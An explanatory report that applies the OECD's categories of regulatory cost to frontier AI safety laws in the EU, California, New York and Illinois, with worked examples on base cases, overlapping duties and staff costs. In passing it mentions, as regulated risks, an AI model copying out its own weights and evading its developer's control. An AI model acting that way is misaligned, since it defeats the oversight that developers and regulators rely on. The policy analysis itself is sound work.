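# What frontier AI safety laws cost developers, measured by the OECD's categories of regulatory cost

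## The OECD cost categories and the duties in frontier AI laws

Frontier AI safety laws regulate the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted such laws since 2024. The laws identify these companies, known as frontier developers, mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). A frontier developer must typically write down how it manages the risk of a catastrophe, publish information about each new model and report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU also requires developers to test their models, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

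The cost of these laws to a developer depends on what is counted. A company's lawyer might count the hours spent on a filing, while an economist might also count a month's delay in releasing a product. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts such costs into categories in its *Regulatory Compliance Cost Assessment Guidance* (2014), a manual for officials who estimate what a rule will cost. The manual covers regulation in general, and its examples include emissions equipment and double-glazed windows. The definitions below follow the text sent to member governments for approval in February 2014.

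### The taxonomy

Regulatory costs, in OECD usage, are all the costs attributable to a requirement, whoever bears them. They branch as follows:

- Regulatory costs
  - Compliance costs: what regulated parties spend to meet a rule, plus what government spends to administer and enforce it
    - Administrative burdens: the cost of duties to produce, keep or hand over information
    - Substantive compliance costs: the added direct cost to the regulated party of meeting the rule, apart from information duties
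      - Implementation costs: learning what the rule requires, planning a response and assigning the work
      - Direct labour costs: wages and related employment costs of the staff who carry out compliance tasks
      - Overhead costs: the share of management, premises and general support attributable to compliance work
      - Equipment costs: capital goods and software that the firm buys in order to comply
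      - Materials costs: the added cost of inputs that the firm changes or uses up in order to comply
      - External services costs: cash that the firm pays to outside suppliers for help in complying
    - Administration and enforcement costs: what government spends on publicising the rule, processing applications, inspecting and imposing sanctions
  - Financial costs: the cost of the capital that compliance ties up, at the rate the firm pays for capital
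  - Opportunity costs: the return lost because resources went to compliance and not to their best other use
  - Indirect costs: second-round costs, often to third parties, that follow from changes in behaviour the rule causes
  - Macroeconomic costs: effects on economy-wide quantities such as GDP and employment

Administrative burdens include the cost of sending forms to an agency, informing third parties, and keeping documents ready for inspection, even if no inspection takes place. Direct labour costs include pension contributions and sick leave, but the cost of a manager who supervises the compliance team counts as an overhead. Firms incur most implementation costs in the first months after a rule is adopted, but they can incur them again whenever they rethink their approach.

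Financial cost and opportunity cost are two ways to value the same capital. Financial cost is what the firm pays to raise it, and opportunity cost is what the firm could have earned by using it elsewhere. The OECD treats them as alternative measures because adding them together would count the capital twice.

The OECD expects compliance costs to make up most of the total regulatory cost in most cases. Other costs are harder to quantify, and second-round effects are especially uncertain. Few single measures have a detectable macroeconomic effect. The OECD still advises officials to mention these other costs where they look significant, so that decision-makers give them some weight.

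A shorter list is often used instead of this tree: labour, overhead, equipment, external services, opportunity cost and macroeconomic cost. The list is convenient, but it mixes two levels. The first four items are subdivisions of substantive compliance costs, which are the direct costs to a firm of meeting a rule. Opportunity and macroeconomic costs fall outside compliance costs. Adding up all six gives a total with no clear meaning, because it can count the same resource twice. An hour of staff time, for instance, can count as labour at the person's wage and again as opportunity cost for the work that person did not do. The OECD gives diverted staff time as an example of opportunity cost.

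The short list also omits administrative burdens, which is a problem for AI laws that consist largely of information duties. The OECD's 2014 guidance does not cover how to measure those burdens either, because governments already had a widely agreed method for costing information duties, the Standard Cost Model, and many manuals on how to use it. An estimate for a frontier AI law that follows only the 2014 guidance will therefore miss much of the cost of paperwork.

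The OECD separates administrative burdens from substantive costs by the kind of duty, but it subdivides substantive costs by what the firm pays for. Writing a report takes staff, desks and software, just as testing a model does, so an engineer's salary can count as either an administrative burden or a substantive cost, depending on whether she spent the week describing a test for a regulator or running it.

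### The European Union

Before estimating a rule's costs, an official has to know how many firms it will cover. The OECD warns that large errors are often more likely in this count than in the cost per firm. Frontier AI laws limit the problem by setting numerical thresholds, and few companies train models large enough to cross them. Even so, the OECD notes that a modest total cost may justify more rigorous analysis when it falls on a few parties.

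The EU AI Act sets the lowest of these thresholds for catastrophic-risk duties, and two of its articles contain most of the duties relevant here. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not the models are at the frontier. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and supply it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

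Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intrusion.

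Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers may sign to show compliance. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information.

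The Code's duties on evaluation go well beyond paperwork. Signatories must assess four kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Developers should bring in qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's test. Evaluators need adequate computing power, staff and access. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, and this access may include versions of the model with minimal guardrails.

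A signatory must name the attackers that its security measures are meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The model counts as an insider if it tries to copy out its own weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The signatory must then adopt measures adequate to stop the attackers it named.

The deadline for reporting an incident to the AI Office depends on the type of incident. A developer has two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Kodama and Chen explain that the developer must file a further report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The reports must include an analysis of the root cause, so the developer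 also has to investigate the incident.

These European duties have applied since August 2025. The Act gives the Commission its powers to enforce them from August 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws share most of their wording. They define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the European one. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large developers.

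All three laws aim at "catastrophic risk". They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

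California passed the first of these laws, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

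Every frontier developer in California must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer only has to give basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish alongside a new model.

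Other Californian duties are ongoing. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees who work on these risks and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

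Under SB 53, a developer describes its own testing and defences, and violates the law if it fails to follow that description. The text of the law in AGORA lists no required tests and sets no minimum standard of security. The substantive cost therefore depends partly on how much the developer chose to promise, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The European Code leaves less room for this, since a signatory takes on outside evaluation and a minimum security goal whatever its own policy would have been.

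New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law but is stricter in places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred, so they may have to report before they finish investigating. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

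New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, covering ownership and contacts, and renew it every two years. The office may write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Each new rule would bring further implementation costs.

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires a large developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers, and dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026.

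The auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The audit report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the state of its internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

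The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, and does not have to test the model again. The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. It does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

The rest of the Illinois act resembles New York's, with 72-hour incident reports and the same penalties, but developers must renew the disclosure statement every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly postponed the framework and audit requirements to 2028. It did not postpone the transparency reports, so for a year large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice they will already have one, because California requires it. Latham & Watkins predicts in *Illinois Joins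 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that programmes built for California and New York will need only modest adjustments to meet the overlapping duties.

New York and Illinois recover the regulator's expenses by charging large developers a pro rata fee. The fee is an expense for the developer, but the OECD treats it as a transfer because it only changes who pays for the agency's spending. An estimate of total cost should therefore include the agency's spending but not the fee, while an estimate of developers' costs should include the fee. Both estimates should exclude fines, since a company pays them for failing to comply.

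### Bills before Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026, but members had proposed three serious bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It began in July as a bill to set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative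 Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised it, and none of the three would now override stronger state laws. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill of their own, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

A federal law of this kind could add to the state laws or partly replace them. All three states let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. California and New York allow this for incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

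The White House has moved faster than Congress. Latham & Watkins note that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Developers that meet this deadline will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

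### Sorting the duties by category

Most of the duties in the three states' laws are to provide or keep information. They include giving frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries, incident reports and disclosure statements to an agency or the public, and keeping unredacted copies for five years. Most of the duties in Article 53 are of the same kind. The cost of writing, checking, publishing and storing these documents is an administrative burden.

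Testing and security, by contrast, are substantive costs because they change what the developer does to its models and its computers, though writing up the test results is an administrative burden. Article 55 ties evaluation to identifying and mitigating systemic risks, and the state frameworks must explain how test results lead to safeguards and affect the decision to deploy. A developer that finds a dangerous capability therefore has to do something about it. If a law required only a published score, the test could arguably be classed as a step in preparing a report.

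The costs of incident reporting split in a similar way. California, New York and Illinois require a short notice with little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. Finding and correcting the fault takes far more work, which counts as a substantive compliance cost.

Audits are the hardest duty to classify. The developer pays an external auditor to examine its conduct. But the audit produces a report for the public and the state, as information duties normally do, so a strict reader could count the whole audit as an administrative burden. The table below counts the auditor's fee as an external service cost, and the work of supplying records and publishing results as an administrative burden. Anyone estimating these costs should at least state how they classify audits, since the audit is the main new expense in the Illinois act.

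The table has no column for implementation costs because every duty brings some. Materials share a column with equipment because AI has no close counterpart to materials such as double-glazed windows. The table also omits financial, opportunity, indirect and macroeconomic costs, which depend less on the type of duty than on how much capital it ties up, how long it delays a release and how other firms and customers respond. For example, applying for approval under the MONITOR Act would be an administrative burden, but the opportunity cost of waiting for an answer could be larger.

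| Duty | Administrative burden | Direct labour and overheads | Equipment and materials | External services | Government's own costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation: frameworks, technical files, transparency reports | Main cost: writing, updating, publishing and storing documents | Little beyond the writing itself | Little | Little | Requesting and reading documents |
| Evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities | Writing up methods and results | Main cost, with computing: staff who design and run tests | Computing power for test runs | Independent evaluators, under the EU Code | The AI Office's own evaluations |
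| Reporting: incidents, internal-use summaries, disclosure statements | Main cost of routine filings | Investigating and correcting faults after an incident | Monitoring software | Outside investigators, if the developer hires them | Receiving and reviewing reports |
| Audit: Illinois, from 2028 | Supplying records, redacting and publishing the report | Correcting the deviations that auditors find | Secure facilities for on-site review | Main cost: the auditor's fee | Receiving audit reports |
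| Security: protection of model weights | Describing security practices in the framework | Security staff | Main cost, with staff: protective hardware and software | Specialist contractors | Checking compliance |

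## Which costs a law adds to what developers already do

If a developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a law requiring the same tests adds little to its costs. The relevant cost is the incremental cost, which is what the developer spends with the law in force minus what it would have spent without it. To calculate this, an official needs a base case, which describes what developers would do, now and in later years, if the law did not exist.

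In an OECD example, 1,000 firms each file four reports a year with a government agency, at $200 a report, and a new rule raises the number to twelve.

- Cost with the new rule: $200 × 1,000 × 12 = $2.4 million a year
- Cost in the base case: $200 × 1,000 × 4 = $800,000 a year
- Incremental cost: $1.6 million a year

The firms now spend $2.4 million on reports, but the new rule accounts for only $1.6 million of it.

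In this example an earlier rule already required the four reports. Firms also do some things for commercial reasons before a law requires them. An AI developer might protect its model weights to keep competitors from stealing them. Officials call such spending "business as usual" and leave it out of the law's cost.

### Setting the base case

The OECD describes two ways to set a base case. An official can start from average practice in the industry, or group firms by what they already do, calculate the cost for each group and add up the results. The OECD suggests grouping firms when their practices vary widely. If nobody knows how many firms belong in each group, the official can still calculate the highest and lowest plausible costs.

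Estimating a law's added cost from developers' average spending can understate it. Suppose a law requires each of five developers to do testing that costs $10 million a year. Three already spend $14 million, one spends $5 million and one spends nothing. Calculated separately for each group, the added cost is $15 million a year: $5 million for the developer that does half the testing and $10 million for the one that does none. But average spending is $9.4 million, which is $600,000 per developer short of the requirement, so an estimate based on the average would be $3 million. That estimate is too low because the average offsets most of the other two developers' shortfall with the first three's spending above the requirement.

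The OECD also warns that overstating current practice understates the cost of a rule. This can happen because the firms that take part in government consultations often have the best practices. Regulators may also be biased, since a rule that looks cheap is more likely to pass. In the example, an official who consulted only the three leaders would conclude that the law cost nothing.

### What developers did before the laws applied

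Some developers had published safety policies well before these laws applied. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

METR checked the policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. xAI's policy lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests, and a timetable for testing.

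Several developers also published reports on new models. Anthropic (2025), writing in September, described its system cards and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Some outside testing also took place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that let a federal agency test their models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in 2026.

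Other developers did much less. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a later edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), in December, just before California's law took effect. It gave the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, those of xAI and Meta a D+, and those of the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D- or an F. These grades reflect expert opinion and do not measure spending, but they suggest that a single average would describe the industry badly.

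Even December 2025 is rather late for a base case, because the EU's duties had applied since August. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the versions of each framework then in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had issued theirs between April and July. xAI's dated from 20 August and Google DeepMind's from 22 September. Some of this work may have been preparation for the laws, in which case counting it all as voluntary would understate their cost.

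### The argument that the laws cost almost nothing

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that being transparent about safety testing was something "Anthropic actually already does". Statements like these support an argument that the laws cost developers almost nothing:

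1. The laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and manage catastrophic risks.
2. Frontier developers already do these things.
3. They would continue to do them without a law.
4. Spending that would happen anyway is not a cost of the law.
5. Therefore the laws cost developers almost nothing.

The rule about spending that would happen anyway restates the definition of incremental cost. The description of the laws is also roughly right for the American states. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But the description leaves out some duties that go beyond the usual voluntary practice, such as regularly sending a state office summaries of the risks from using models internally.

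The evidence is weaker for the claims that developers already comply and that they would continue to without the law. It comes largely from a company with a strong safety programme, which is the source of bias the OECD warns about. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, names only one frontier developer, Anthropic, among the bill's supporters.

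### A developer with a full safety programme

The argument works best for a company like Anthropic, but even Anthropic had to write a new document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said when announcing it that much of the content reflected practices it had followed for years. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so it has two documents to maintain and keep consistent, as well as new filings to make.

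OpenAI (2026) also published a new framework for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May and kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

The EU Code can also add substantive work for a leading developer. METR lists three areas of risk in OpenAI's voluntary policy: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and says it is still working out how to assess it. Google DeepMind's voluntary framework already covered harmful manipulation by late 2025, so the duty probably adds less work for Google DeepMind.

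It is fair to say that California's law adds almost nothing to the testing and security work of a developer that already has a full safety programme. That is less true of paperwork, or of the EU Code.

### A developer with a small safety programme

xAI shows what happens when the claim about existing practice fails. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave the company an F overall. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breach of xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model.

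An official estimating the costs the law adds could not dismiss xAI as a marginal case. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above California's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The count is probably incomplete, since Anthropic also publishes a framework under the law, but there are so few firms that one with a weak safety programme could change the total added cost.

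How much a developer with almost no existing safety practices has to spend depends on the law. In California, it must pay to prepare the required documents, but it can avoid much of the cost of testing by promising little testing. The EU Code leaves less room for this, so nearly the whole cost of the required programme is incremental for a signatory starting from almost nothing.

These figures assume that the developer complies. A company that signs the Code but delays the work also delays the cost. The French company Mistral had signed the Code by September 2025, according to *AI Audits*, a memo on third-party auditing. Yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine developers and urged it to publish a full safety framework. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

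### A developer that would have cut its programme

Suppose a developer already spends $10 million a year on safety testing when a law starts to require it. Without the law, competition would have led the developer to cut this to $4 million from the second year. The law therefore adds $6 million a year from then on, or $24 million over the first five years before discounting. An official who assumes that current practice would have continued without the law would find no added cost.

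The OECD tells officials that it is usually inadequate to assume that the current position will continue, and that a base case should allow for market dynamics and other factors likely to change what firms do.

In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic said that developers already followed the practices it requires, but warned that without the law they could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Both statements can be true, but they imply different costs. If developers would have kept their programmes anyway, the law costs them little and changes little. If the law stops them from making cuts, its cost includes the money they would have saved, and the testing that money pays for is part of its benefit. Supporters who count that benefit therefore cannot put the cost at zero.

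There is some evidence that competition weakens voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited what competitors were doing. This does not show that they cut their testing budgets. In the same report, the institute found that all four and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and credited OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations.

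The laws may also prevent fewer cuts than supporters hope. Anthropic weakened its pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR still listed version 2.2 in December 2025, so the change came around or after the time California's law took effect. The law did not prevent it, probably because the pledge was in the voluntary policy, not the compliance framework. A developer can weaken even its compliance framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic claimed only that developers could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". The cost of California's law therefore includes only the spending that a developer maintains to avoid announcing a cut.

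A base case can also rise over time. If developers hire and keep the outside auditors that the White House wants in place by the end of 2026, less of the cost of Illinois's audits in 2028 will be incremental.

### Overlapping laws

A large developer may have to follow the EU Code and three state laws at once. The OECD measures a new rule against a continuation of existing policy, so the base case for each law includes the laws already in force. The order in which the laws take effect therefore affects how much each one appears to cost.

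For a developer that already meets the EU Code, the state laws add little new testing. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. Much of the paperwork also overlaps. OpenAI uses one document as both its California framework and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document's definition of the EU risk category "loss of control" includes a category from California's law: conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

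The state laws also overlap with one another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard. The table lists the laws in order, with the main duties each adds to those before it.

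| Law | Main additions for a developer that already meets the EU Code |
|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports to a state office; monthly updates to employees who report concerns anonymously |
| New York, from January 2027 | A disclosure statement every two years; incident reports to a second state within 72 hours; a share of the regulator's costs |
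| Illinois, from January 2027 | A yearly disclosure statement; incident reports to a third state; a share of the regulator's costs; an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the largest of these additions.

*AI Audits* describes developers' objection that a patchwork of state laws multiplies their fixed costs, because each law can have its own definitions, formats and deadlines. It proposes a single dossier for each model, based on the report that the EU Code already requires. OpenAI's combined framework applies a similar idea to company policy. Incident reports are harder to combine, because one serious incident could require separate notices to the EU and all three states, with different deadlines.

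A shared document raises the question of which law to charge for it. Suppose three laws all require the same document, which costs $900,000 a year, and each also requires separate filings that cost $50,000. The developer spends $1.05 million in total. Four ways of dividing the cost give very different results:

| Method | Earliest law | Second law | Third law | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat each law as if it were the only one | $950,000 | $950,000 | $950,000 | $2,850,000 |
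| Charge the document to the earliest law | $950,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Divide the document equally | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Charge each law what its repeal would save | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

When three laws require the same document, estimating each law's cost as if it were the only one and adding the results counts the document three times. Estimating each law's cost as the amount its repeal would save leaves the document out, because the other two laws would still require it. The savings from repeal are still the right figure for a state deciding whether to repeal its own law. An official estimating the combined cost of all three laws should compare having them all in force with having none, and count the document once.

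The OECD's rule about existing policy implies that the cost of the shared document should be attributed to the earliest law that requires it. Most of that cost is therefore attributed to EU law for a developer that operates in Europe, and to California law for one that does not. If Congress overrode all three state laws, a developer operating in Europe would avoid the cost of the separate filings and the Illinois audit, but it would still need most of the shared document.

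## Staff time and overheads

Most duties in frontier AI laws take up staff time. An official can estimate the cost of that time by multiplying five numbers:

**Labour cost per year = hours per task × hourly wage × on-cost multiplier × times per year × number of firms**

On-costs are what an employer pays on top of wages, such as pension contributions, payroll taxes and sick leave. They differ little between firms in the same country, so officials usually add a standard percentage. The OECD cites 16.5% of wages from the Australian state of Victoria, which gives a multiplier of 1.165. The multiplier may need to be larger in countries with higher social security contributions.

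### Why hours are harder to estimate than wages

An official estimating staff costs can look up wages in national statistics, and raise the figure if the work needs technical skill or judgement, but no one collects statistics on how long it takes to write a safety framework. That time depends on how the company organises the work, how much of it the company already does and how cautious its lawyers are. The company itself may not know how long the work takes, because it has invoices for outside consultants but no separate record of the time its researchers spend answering questions from the legal team.

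The OECD therefore tells officials to take particular care when estimating staff hours, and suggests several ways to do it. Officials can survey the affected firms, ask outside experts or use a figure from a similar rule. The German government's manual lists standard times for common tasks. If none of these methods works, officials can break the duty into tasks and estimate the time each one takes, which the OECD calls process analysis.

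A survey of frontier developers would be cheap because there are so few, but every company that answered would have an interest in the result. The OECD warns that industry has a clear incentive to overstate costs, since a government is less likely to adopt a rule that looks expensive.

### The Standard Cost Model

The Standard Cost Model, the usual method for costing information duties, began in the Netherlands and applies the labour formula in finer detail. The official lists every information duty in a law, then the data each duty requires, then the activities needed to produce the data, such as collecting figures, drafting and filing. The official multiplies the time each activity takes by an hourly rate and adds the results to get the cost of meeting the duty once, then multiplies that by the number of firms and the number of times a year each firm must meet the duty.

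Estimates of staff time usually come from interviews with a handful of firms. They are meant to describe a "normally efficient" business, so that one unusually inefficient firm does not distort the result. This works well for a tax form that 100,000 similar shops fill in, but less well for frontier AI laws, which cover a few companies with very different safety programmes. If, for example, Anthropic needed 50 extra hours for a report and xAI needed 500, neither figure would be typical, and it would make more sense to estimate each company separately.

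Because the model covers only information duties, it also leaves out the hours that staff spend running tests.

### The one-off cost of learning a rule

Implementation costs, such as the time staff spend reading a new law, arise mostly in the first year, so an estimate should separate them from annual costs.

California's official assessment of some new privacy rules shows how much less time compliance can take after the first year. According to Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the state's economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours to carry out a required risk assessment in the first year, and 15% to 30% of that, or 18 to 36 hours, in each later year. The ten-year total is therefore 282 to 444 hours, with 27% to 43% of it in the first year. Treating the first year as typical would give a total of 1,200 hours, roughly three to four times as high.

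Those percentages are based on a rule that stays the same. New York amended its RAISE Act three months after the first signing, so a company that had studied the original text had to compare it with the amended version. But the state laws are so similar that a lawyer who knows California's can read the Illinois act looking only for differences.

### A transparency report at frontier-lab pay

The table shows a simple process analysis for the transparency report that California requires from a large developer with each new model. The hours are illustrative.

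| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Collecting and checking evaluation results | 120 |
| Drafting the summaries of risk assessments | 80 |
| Legal review | 60 |
| Security review and redaction | 20 |
| Publishing the report and storing records | 20 |
| **Total** | **300** |

Suppose the staff earn an average salary of $400,000 for 2,000 hours a year, or $200 an hour, and the developer releases four models a year. The annual cost for this one developer is:

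300 hours × $200 × 1.165 × 4 reports × 1 firm = $279,600

The cost estimate depends heavily on the wage assumed. For the privacy rules, California's economists used $91.14 an hour for software developers and $100.61 for lawyers. At the software developers' rate, the same four reports would cost about $127,000.

The base case affects the estimate even more. If the developer would have spent 240 of the 300 hours on a system card anyway, the law adds 60 hours per report, and the incremental cost is $55,920 a year.

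### Whether share awards count as wages

AI developers often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose the same employees also receive shares worth $600,000 a year, or $300 for each hour they work. Counting the shares raises the annual cost of the four reports by $360,000 to $639,600, more than double the cost based on salary alone.

The OECD's definition of direct labour costs covers wages and an open-ended list of other employment costs, which does not mention share awards. An official could leave share awards out because they take no cash from the company. An employee's award also stays the same whether or not she spends a week on a transparency report, but so does her salary. An official who excluded the shares for that reason would have to exclude the wages too, and would then count compliance work by existing staff as costing nothing.

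Share awards should count as part of staff pay. A company gives them in return for work, and its existing shareholders pay for them by owning a smaller part of the company. If the developer had to hire someone to write the reports, it would probably have to offer her shares. But a compliance specialist may receive a far smaller award than a leading researcher, so the official should use the pay of the people who would do the work.

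The value of shares on the day the company awards them is a better measure of what it agreed to pay for the work than their later value. An award worth $600,000 on that day might be worth $2 million two years later, but the increase would reflect investors' opinion of the company, not the cost of writing reports. Since officials may disagree about whether to count shares and how to value them, an estimate should give the cost both with and without them.

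This makes frontier developers something of an exception to the OECD's advice. The number of hours is usually the main uncertainty, but here the hourly cost of the same person could be $233 or $533 depending on the definition used, and an outsider may not know the size of the awards.

### The Commerce Department's 333 hours

The US government has made one estimate of the hours that frontier developers would spend on reporting, in a rule proposed by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (Federal Register, 11 September 2024). The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a computing cluster above a certain size.

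Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any such activity planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which had to cover:

- training activities and the security measures protecting them
- who owned the model weights and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities
- other information about safety, reliability or national security

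A company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to revise any answers the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification.

The bureau estimated that all this would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It believed that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not explain how it reached the 5,000-hour estimate or give a cost in dollars.

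If 15 companies responded, the average would be 333 hours each. That is the minimum for each company, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) treats it as the maximum. If the total of 5,000 hours is right and only five companies respond, the average rises to 1,000 hours each.

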